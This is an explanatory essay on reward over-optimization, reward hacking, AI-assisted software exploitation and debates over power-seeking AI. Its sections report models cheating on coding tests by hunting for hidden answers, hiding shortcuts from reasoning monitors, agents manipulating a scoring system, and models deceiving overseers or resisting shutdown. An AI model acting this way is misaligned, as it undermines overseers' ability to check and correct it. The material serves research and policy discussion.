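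KL = Σ P · ln(P / Q) (over all outputs)

The KL divergence between the original and new models is zero when they behave identically. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalizing this divergence is unreliable if the original model's scores have a tail heavier than any exponential. In that case, for any average score and any limit on the KL divergence above zero, some new model exceeds that score while staying within the limit.

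The proof constructs such a model. It takes the outputs that score above a high level t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least c to the average. They add at most about

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

to the KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table applies this to scores that follow a power law with an a of 1.4 starting at 1, which have an average of 3.5. It sets c to 10.

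| Level t | Outputs above t, original model | Outputs above t, new model | New average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100 | 38 | 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 100,000 | 38 | 0.00007 |

The model in the second row has a high average score because of one output in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average true value hardly changes unless true value is heavy-tailed too. If the scores followed a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.00007 could raise the average score by at most 0.012 standard deviations.

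The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. An output that the original model produces once in 250 million tries is unlikely to appear in a run of a few million. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. A model can then raise its average score most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme, to the detriment of its ordinary answers.

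Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce an error when the real outcomes are also heavy-tailed. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so an agent trained on capped profits and losses has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It rises faster when a rare output becomes many times more common. They prove that the penalty limits the average score for a family of tails thinner than a power law. It would also work in the power-law example above, but only if its order, the setting that controls its severity, is greater than 3.5.

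Real scores may not have heavy tails. Many developers score outputs with a reward model, an AI model trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random sequences and on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one test was ambiguous. The team then searched for extreme scores with a method designed to defeat chatbots' safety training. The best input they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. That input was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 to the KL divergence and only 0.02 to the average score.

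This is evidence against the heavy-tailed case for those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to distort the scores to produce the failure, for example by raising them to the eighth power. The distorted score then generally kept rising under the KL penalty, while a stronger reward model's rating rose at first and later collapsed.

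### Over-optimization experiments

Zhang and colleagues followed a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Over-optimization means optimizing for a proxy so far that the true result gets worse. To detect it, researchers need to know the true value of a huge number of outputs, which would be too expensive to get from human raters. Gao and colleagues therefore used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained proxy models on its judgements, optimized against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

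The gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence and A and B as constants that differ between the two methods:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (A − B·ln d)

The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at 2.7 times. Best-of-n selection rarely gets that far, because its KL divergence is only about ln n − 1. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 outputs, erasing the gain would take about 50 billion outputs.

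The fall is puzzling if reward models are light-tailed, because independent light-tailed error should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent and that outputs with large errors tend to be bad ones. (They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, had them.) An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this could happen. A model gives three possible answers:

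| Answer | How often | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correlates strongly with quality (0.88), and choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. But among 100 answers, the exploit appears 87% of the time and always scores highest, so average quality falls to 0.47. This fall comes from a scoring error that favours a bad answer, not from a heavy tail.

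*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

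Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of outputs was more accurate than average. The six exceptions were all on a Python programming test. One model was most accurate when it chose between 2 programs, and its accuracy was 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, choosing by score was always less accurate than choosing at random, by as much as 8 to 17 points. The study used only 32 outputs per prompt, so it could not detect faults in much rarer outputs.

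### Models that game their grading

Programming is also where models most visibly game their grading, or "reward hack". An automatic test can confirm that a program works, but not how the model produced it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's raw storage, and then the whole disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers.

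A process that only samples outputs can exploit a scoring error only by chance. These models searched for errors, which is closer to what an intelligent adversary does.

Teaching a model good values first may not be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, received character training and then reinforcement learning in coding environments that it could cheat. The evaluation used tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. The model still cheated despite its character training.

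Penalizing a model for talking about shortcuts can lead it to keep taking them but mention them less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end as at the start.

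This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The written reasoning was itself a proxy for the model's behavior, and training found solutions that satisfied the proxy.

Developers may also be able to detect shortcuts that a model doesn't mention by looking inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat and that detectors can pick it up. But if developers trained a model to avoid setting off the detector, the detector would become another proxy.

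### When an exploited error becomes dangerous

Most of these failures do little damage. A copied answer spoils a training run, and even the "catastrophic" result in Kwa and colleagues' theorem is a model about as useful as the original. Heavy-tailed error in a score also does not imply heavy-tailed harm, because an output whose score is 935 points too high may be nonsense that hurts nobody.

A model can cause a large loss only if it has the means. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on an internal safety test. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. After finding the answers, they studied how to manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. An agent doesn't need lasting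 goals of its own to break into another company's systems for a test result.

Harm also has to accompany high scores. If the two are unrelated, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is no more likely to be disastrous than one picked at random. If whatever raises the score also raises the harm, picking the highest-scoring output means picking the most harmful of the 100, which makes an extreme loss about 100 times as likely without changing *a*. A trading agent scored on yearly profit might come close to this second case, because selling insurance against a market crash is profitable every year until the crash.

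Cheating may also spread from trivial tasks to serious ones. The blog post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to cheat on tasks with minor harms raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harms from 28% to 78%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, so the effect could be smaller in real use.

All copies of a model share what it learned in training, so an exploit that works in one place can appear wherever developers use the same model and the same score. The damage spreads less if a team notices the first case early and repairs the score, as the *Maco-RL* team did. In Google's run, the penalty made the first case harder to notice.

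## Human attackers who use AI to find software flaws

A model that can find leaked answers in a coding test can also find flaws in other people's software. Since 2025, spies and criminals have used AI in real attacks. AI could make large losses more likely in two ways. Easier searches raise the search breadth n, which multiplies the chance of an extreme loss but normally leaves the tail exponent a unchanged. Faster preparation or weaker detection would lower r/g, which equals a in the planning-time model of terrorism, making the tail heavier.

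### How cheap the search has become

When a software company publishes a security update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack machines that haven't installed it yet. Writing the exploit, the program that takes advantage of the flaw, used to require scarce experts. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's AI models could do this work. Claude Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 21 updates to the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. These exploits took full control of the test machine, and no other model tested produced any. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 18 Firefox updates, compared with two for the next best model, though these attacked only one component of the browser.

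Anthropic tested its own models, but the research group Epoch AI got a similar result with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026).

Some models are much cheaper to run than others. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an attempt at a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. $1,000 therefore buys about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek gets less far in each.

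If AI lets every attacker examine 100 times as many options, an extreme loss becomes up to 100 times as likely but the tail exponent a stays the same, even if search breadth varies enormously between attackers. With a search-breadth exponent b of 0.5, the chance rises only tenfold, again at every size of loss. The tail gets heavier only if AI makes attackers more unequal. Xiao and colleagues argue that the main constraint is now a few thousand dollars and access to a model, which suggests that search breadth will increasingly depend on money. If attackers' budgets are more unequal than their skills were, a could fall. But a could rise, even with many more attacks, if AI mainly helps amateurs catch up with states.

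Attackers who use the same model may also find the same flaws, so their combined searches may turn up fewer distinct flaws than the number of attackers suggests. In October 2026, several teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team heard only that a PHP problem was coming and found the same flaw that night. This overlap does little to protect websites, because a single flaw in PHP exposes most of them at once.

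### Faster attacks and the tail exponent

In 2017 the WannaCry worm began spreading around the world 59 days after Microsoft released the update that would have stopped it. In 2023 a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear. Mythos Preview built all eight of its Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. Real attackers have also become fast. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream who saw one attacker build a working exploit within nine hours of a flaw being announced.

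For the Firefox updates in the test, the median gap between publishing a fix in the source code and releasing it to users was 19 days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. The table shows how long attackers could use an exploit before users could get the update.

| Time needed to build the exploit | Days of exposure with a 19-day gap | Days of exposure with a 7-day gap |
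|---|---|---|
| 59 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 5 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 18.5 | 6.5 |

With weekly releases, an attacker who needs 12 hours has six and a half days left before the next update. When the gap was 19 days, an attacker who needed two weeks had only five days left. Users who don't install the update immediately remain exposed for longer.

Building exploits faster doesn't necessarily lower a, however. Suppose every attack, large or small, requires one month to build an exploit, and AI eliminates that month. With the terrorism model's r of 0.14 a month, about 15% more attacks of every size would escape detection, but a would stay at 1.4. To lower a, AI has to speed up the work that makes an attack bigger. If building exploits takes a fifth of the time spent on that work and AI makes it instantaneous, g rises by a quarter and a falls to 1.12. If AI doubled the speed of the whole operation,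 a would fall to 0.7. These figures are only illustrative, because r and g are unknown for hackers and the damage from a hack may not grow exponentially with preparation.

The tests are even less informative about r, the risk of discovery. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt never ends the attack. Even without these obstacles, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, typically stalled at around step 11 of a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AI may also help defenders detect intruders. If AI doubled both r and g, a would not change.

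### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban customers, which gives it a chance to stop an attack early. It loses that chance once it releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run a private copy.

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the American government's evaluator, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model released four months earlier. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM 5.3. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have about half a year to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone.

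Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Attackers often don't need to do this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but retrying a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that releasing such models leads to disaster. In early autumn, Lambert argued that GLM 5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence of harm more than a month after its release. After the wave of attacks in October, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the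 victim visits the attacker's website.

### Attacks since 2025

The clearest cases of state use are espionage. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. It also says that suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. These cases show that AI can carry out much of an attack, but they reveal little about the size of losses because spies usually want to stay unnoticed.

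*The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) describes a criminal hacker who used ARTEX, an AI system for testing computer defences, from late September to early October. So many incidents came to light in October that security experts called it "Black October", although Lake notes that human error caused some of them.

The largest loss came on 29 October, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an operation that had begun in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and calls it possibly the largest financial theft ever. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that the hackers used a sham job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools.

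Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. On 20 October the attackers used Binance's tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". The hackers could still have used AI to work faster, and Segal was relying on what Binance had made public. But the theft is poor evidence that AI-assisted search leads to larger losses. The hackers prepared for at least four months without anyone stopping them, so the main failure was in detection. The theft also suggests that a company's AI tool may create a different danger by connecting computers that an intruder would otherwise have to break into one by one.

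The size of the theft also doesn't show that the tail has changed. If a is 0.9, as Eling and colleagues estimated for malicious cyber losses, a record-breaking theft has a 29% chance of being at least four times the previous record. Binance's co-chief executive said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), so customers may have lost far less than the reported total.

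### Repairing the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software, which they know better than outsiders do. One fix protects every copy on which it is installed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within about a month.

With the help of AI, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to stronger models and to better ways of directing them and filtering out false reports. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders can now win "decisively".

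Few other projects have kept up. Five months after Glasswing began, the security company VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of Glasswing's findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and those people had fixed just 0.8%. At that pace, nearly all the flaws will still be unfixed when free models can find them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds the low number of repairs odd and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing the details outsiders need to judge how many of the findings matter. Anthropic agrees that finding flaws is now easier than the work people must do to verify, report and repair them.

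Partial repairs lower an attacker's chance of success by less than the share of weak points fixed. In the system of 100 points, where a fully informed attacker succeeds 63% of the time, finding and fixing half the weak points first lowers that rate to 39%. Fixing 90% of them lowers it to 10%, and fixing 99% lowers it to 1%. Mozilla's optimism therefore makes sense for a well-staffed project that can fix almost everything, but not for one that fixes a few flaws in a hundred.

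Defenders also have to decide which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as unlikely or less likely targets for attackers, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. The ratings are based on what human attackers are likely to do by themselves, so a company that follows the ratings may leave machines exposed to attackers who use AI.

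Keeping a flaw secret gives defenders little extra time. The finders of the PHP flaws planned to distribute the repair before announcing them, but the news came out more than six hours early. The American cybersecurity agency CISA first said it had seen no attacks using the flaws, but five days later it listed them as actively exploited. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has so far made flaws easier to exploit without speeding up repairs, but that this could be temporary if AI becomes able to install updates safely by itself. The experts Axios interviewed expected attackers to keep the advantage for two to three years.

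### Biology, where each test takes longer

AI-assisted search works well on software because a model can test thousands of ideas on its own copy of a program. In biology, someone has to carry out each test by hand, so good ideas are less useful to a person who can't do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence that AI had not yet turned amateurs into capable biologists, but a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and today's models are much stronger. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

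### What would show a heavier tail

If AI only raises n, losses of every large size should become more common by the same factor. If it lowers a, the frequency of the largest losses should rise by the largest factor. When a is 0.9, about 1 in 8 losses above $10 million also exceeds $100 million, and when a is 0.7, about 1 in 5 does. Researchers could look for that change by comparing losses before and after attackers began using AI, with the same threshold and the same kinds of victims. They would also have to count all the losses from one shared flaw as a single event, because otherwise they would record a PHP attack on 1,000 companies as 1,000 moderate losses.

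An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would require about 250 losses above the threshold in each period. Eling and colleagues had only a few dozen. Losses are also often reported late, so many from October 2026 will not appear in Advisen until 2028.

The nearest thing to evidence so far is a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, which The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) summarizes. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps companies recover from attacks, saw three times as many in October as a year earlier, while Sophos and Huntress saw no increase. Only Rapid7 separated its figures by severity. Its incidents rose 41% but severe breaches stayed level, so the severe share fell by about 29%. If AI had increased attacks of every size by the same percentage, severe breaches would have risen 41% too.

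One firm's figures for one month can't settle the matter, especially since they count breaches, not money lost. Counts like these may also miss some of the worst cases. Sygnia had no staff available by 29 October and turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year. Such a shortage could increase losses, because companies that rely on the same few recovery firms can't all get help at once. Attackers also have limited capacity. When one of Sygnia's clients tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

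## AI agents with harmful goals: passive hazard or adversary

The hackers in these cases chose the targets and used AI as a tool. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers what would happen if an AI system had harmful aims of its own, and gives the main argument for treating advanced AI as an adversary rather than a passive hazard.

### From a flawed objective to the pursuit of power

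Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board. A system with all three properties could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if someone tried to turn it off.

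The argument has six steps, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control.
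6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all six steps at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He estimated the first step at 65%. If that stays fixed, a fairly small increase in the average estimate for the other five, from about 60% to about 69%, doubles the result from 5% to 10%.

The argument depends most on the link between having a flawed objective and seeking power. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that manages electricity for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objective, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers can notice the problem and replace the system. This would be harder if the system predicted their interference and acted to prevent it.

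Carlsmith expects capable planners with flawed objectives to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires more money and computing power. This idea is called instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw a simple version when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

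One objection is that people make plans too, and most of them don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection is that evolution favoured power-seeking in humans, whereas developers can train AI systems not to seek power. Carlsmith takes this more seriously and agrees that such training might work, but it would have to produce a system that understands how useful power is and still never considers plans to get it.

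### Why tests and repairs might fail

An AI system with harmful aims would have a reason to behave better in tests than in service if it understood that passing would bring it more freedom to act. Passive hazards don't adapt to tests or countermeasures. An aircraft's weak wing is just as weak on a test flight as in service, and nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't act to prevent the cleanup.

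Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and their tests catch 90% of such faults. If the system passes, the chance of a fault drops to about 1%. Now suppose the fault is a harmful goal, and the system recognizes tests so well that they catch only 10% of such cases. If the system passes, the chance drops only from 10% to about 9%.

Mistakes with a power-seeking AI could also get harder to fix over time. Carlsmith thinks such an AI is more like an engineered virus than an aircraft, because it can spread after it escapes and become harder to contain. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, each of which did limited damage.

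Weaker systems may give some warning by misbehaving clumsily, but Carlsmith doubts that this will be enough. If developers penalize a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies developers can detect. More capable systems will also get caught less often, whether or not their aims have improved. And companies may continue despite the warnings, just as governments have not solved climate change even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

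A system that sought power could still fail to get it. It would need computing power, money and usually secrecy, and laboratories and factories are slow to build and hard to hide. Its opponents would have AI systems of their own. Carlsmith regards the step from seeking power to holding it as a serious obstacle.

### Whether alignment resembles computer security

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, requires the habits of computer security. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares designing a bridge, which has to stay up, with designing a code, which has to defeat every attack that opponents can think of. Even years without a successful attack don't prove that a code meets this standard.

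A powerful AI could put the same strain on its designers without any hostility towards them. One example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay, who was working with Yudkowsky, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. The agent would be working as designed, since it maximizes only reward. Claiming that an objective is safe therefore means claiming that no harmful plan would score higher than the best harmless one.

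Yudkowsky's rule, quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, is to avoid ever facing a hostile superhuman AI, rather than to build better defences against one. As Carlsmith paraphrases him, developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill them, instead of systems that search and find none.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reject the comparison with security. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents or employers have over a person, because developers can adjust its internal workings directly, decide everything it sees during training, and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

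Pope also argues that the training process is not an adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because hackers adapt to it. But nobody is trying to defeat a training method, so one that produces a well-behaved AI 99% of the time will not get worse in the same way. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but argues that this possibility doesn't make the work of preventing it adversarial.

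A training method that succeeds 99% of the time may become less reliable as models improve, even though nothing in training opposes the method. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, as Sam Marks observes in a comment on Byrnes's essay, and a more capable model has more ways to make a bad answer look good. Marks also imagines a model that knows its overseers press a thumbs-up button when they are satisfied. If the button press and the satisfaction always occur together in training, the model could learn to aim for either. Even if the success rate stayed at 99%, using the method on 50 separate models would leave a 39% chance of at least one failure.

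Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt replies that this works only if each generation has the intended aims. Safeguards that keep one generation from doing harm aren't enough, because they may not hold for its successor. The chance of success at each step also matters. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%, but at 95% per step it falls to about 60%.

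Belrose answered some of Byrnes's objections in the same discussion by pointing out that developers can stop an AI's reasoning at any point, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or restore an earlier version. These are advantages over dealing with a human opponent, who can't be reset. But someone has to notice a problem before restoring an earlier version, so the difficulty with tests remains.

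*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees that an AI pursuing long-term aims with great force would be dangerous if those aims were even slightly wrong, but argues that developers don't need to build such systems, especially at the intermediate levels of ability where AI could first help with safety research. If so, the danger depends partly on what developers choose to build.

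### Useful power and catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful and denies that much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent will pursue power.
- Many kinds of agent will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

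Only the last would support a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could not be caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI might likewise value power but value other things more.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument. In a simplified version of their theorem, an agent will end up permanently in one of 11 states, one of which is being switched off. If the agent is equally likely to have any preference ranking of these states, there is only a 1 in 11 chance that it ranks being switched off first. Otherwise, it does better by avoiding being switched off.

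Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with a "Dreamland" of 100 harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland then contains 100 of the 110 states, so one of its states comes first in 91% of rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and cause no trouble. If that seems too easy because a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, then counting states can't show that agents will resist being switched off either.

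Thorstad is right to distinguish the number of possible goals from the chance that training produces them. Most passers-by are not dangerous to an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

This is a strong objection to the theorem but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who treats instrumental convergence as a prediction about real systems and needs only some of them to seek power. Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents, so it could be true even if 1 widely used system in 1,000 sought power. That system would still be dangerous, but it would have to overcome the other 999 as well as the people using them.

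Thorstad also doubts that training will produce aims this extreme. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that a language model can understand an instruction better than Russell's imaginary machine, but not what a model will do under pressure to get a result. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, cheated on coding tasks despite its character training.

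### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate treats AI too much like a person. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend addressing catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from failures. They argue that drastic measures based on a fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society over decades and judges that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track".

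Narayanan and Kapoor object that alignment research assumes AI systems will act by themselves in high-stakes situations, though people do not normally run safety-critical equipment that way, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their article. They compare the search for an aligned model to trying to build a computer that nobody could use for bad purposes. They would rather treat AI safety like cybersecurity, where defenders keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses and never expect to finish.

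Yudkowsky also appeals to computer security but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor. They differ over whether defenders get another chance after a failure. A company can repair its software after a break-in because the intruder rarely gains enough control to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works as long as people can still make repairs after AI failures. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky worry about a failure that leaves people unable to make them.

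The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claim that control without alignment is sufficient. It also rejects giving some risks low priority by labeling them "speculative". *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

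Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. A forecast of the median can be right and still miss most of the risk, because similar medians can accompany very different chances of extreme loss. If losses follow a power law, for example, the median is 1.6 times the threshold when the tail exponent *a* is 1.4, and 2.7 times when *a* is 0.7. The chance of a loss more than 10,000 times the threshold is about 1 in 400,000 in the first case and 1 in 630 in the second.

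### Catastrophe without goals

AI could also cause a catastrophe without having any aims. People can supply the planning and use AI for the skilled work. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own and served those of the people who built and directed it. Organizations can also cause disasters through carelessness, as at Chernobyl, and an AI company might lose control of a dangerous model in the same way.

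Anyone who thinks only AI with its own goals is dangerous will overlook human misuse of AI and accidents that involve no adversary. These dangers could arrive sooner, because they require only a capable system, not one that plans for itself. Defenders also know more about them. The police can arrest a person who misuses AI, and a person can direct only so many systems at once, a limit that an AI with its own goals would not have.

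### What AI models have done so far

Most of the evidence about AI systems with unintended aims comes from experiments and minor incidents. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, collects many of them. When researchers asked some models to win at chess, the models hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. Another system trained on a racing game in which a coin always lay along the route. When the coin appeared elsewhere, the system detoured to get it and sometimes lost the race. OpenAI's o3 told users that it had run code on a laptop, which it could not do, and sometimes insisted on this when they challenged it. In other tests, models have deceived their overseers or tried to avoid restrictions, retraining or shutdown.

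Of these incidents, the behaviour towards overseers is the best evidence of an adversary, because only it involves a response to defences. The coin-seeking system had learned the wrong goal but wasn't responding to attempts to stop it, so it was a passive hazard by the definition used here. The chess models exploited a weakness in a program that was not a defence against them. The tests with overseers show that models can respond to defences, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. 80,000 Hours calls the evidence suggestive and far from definitive.

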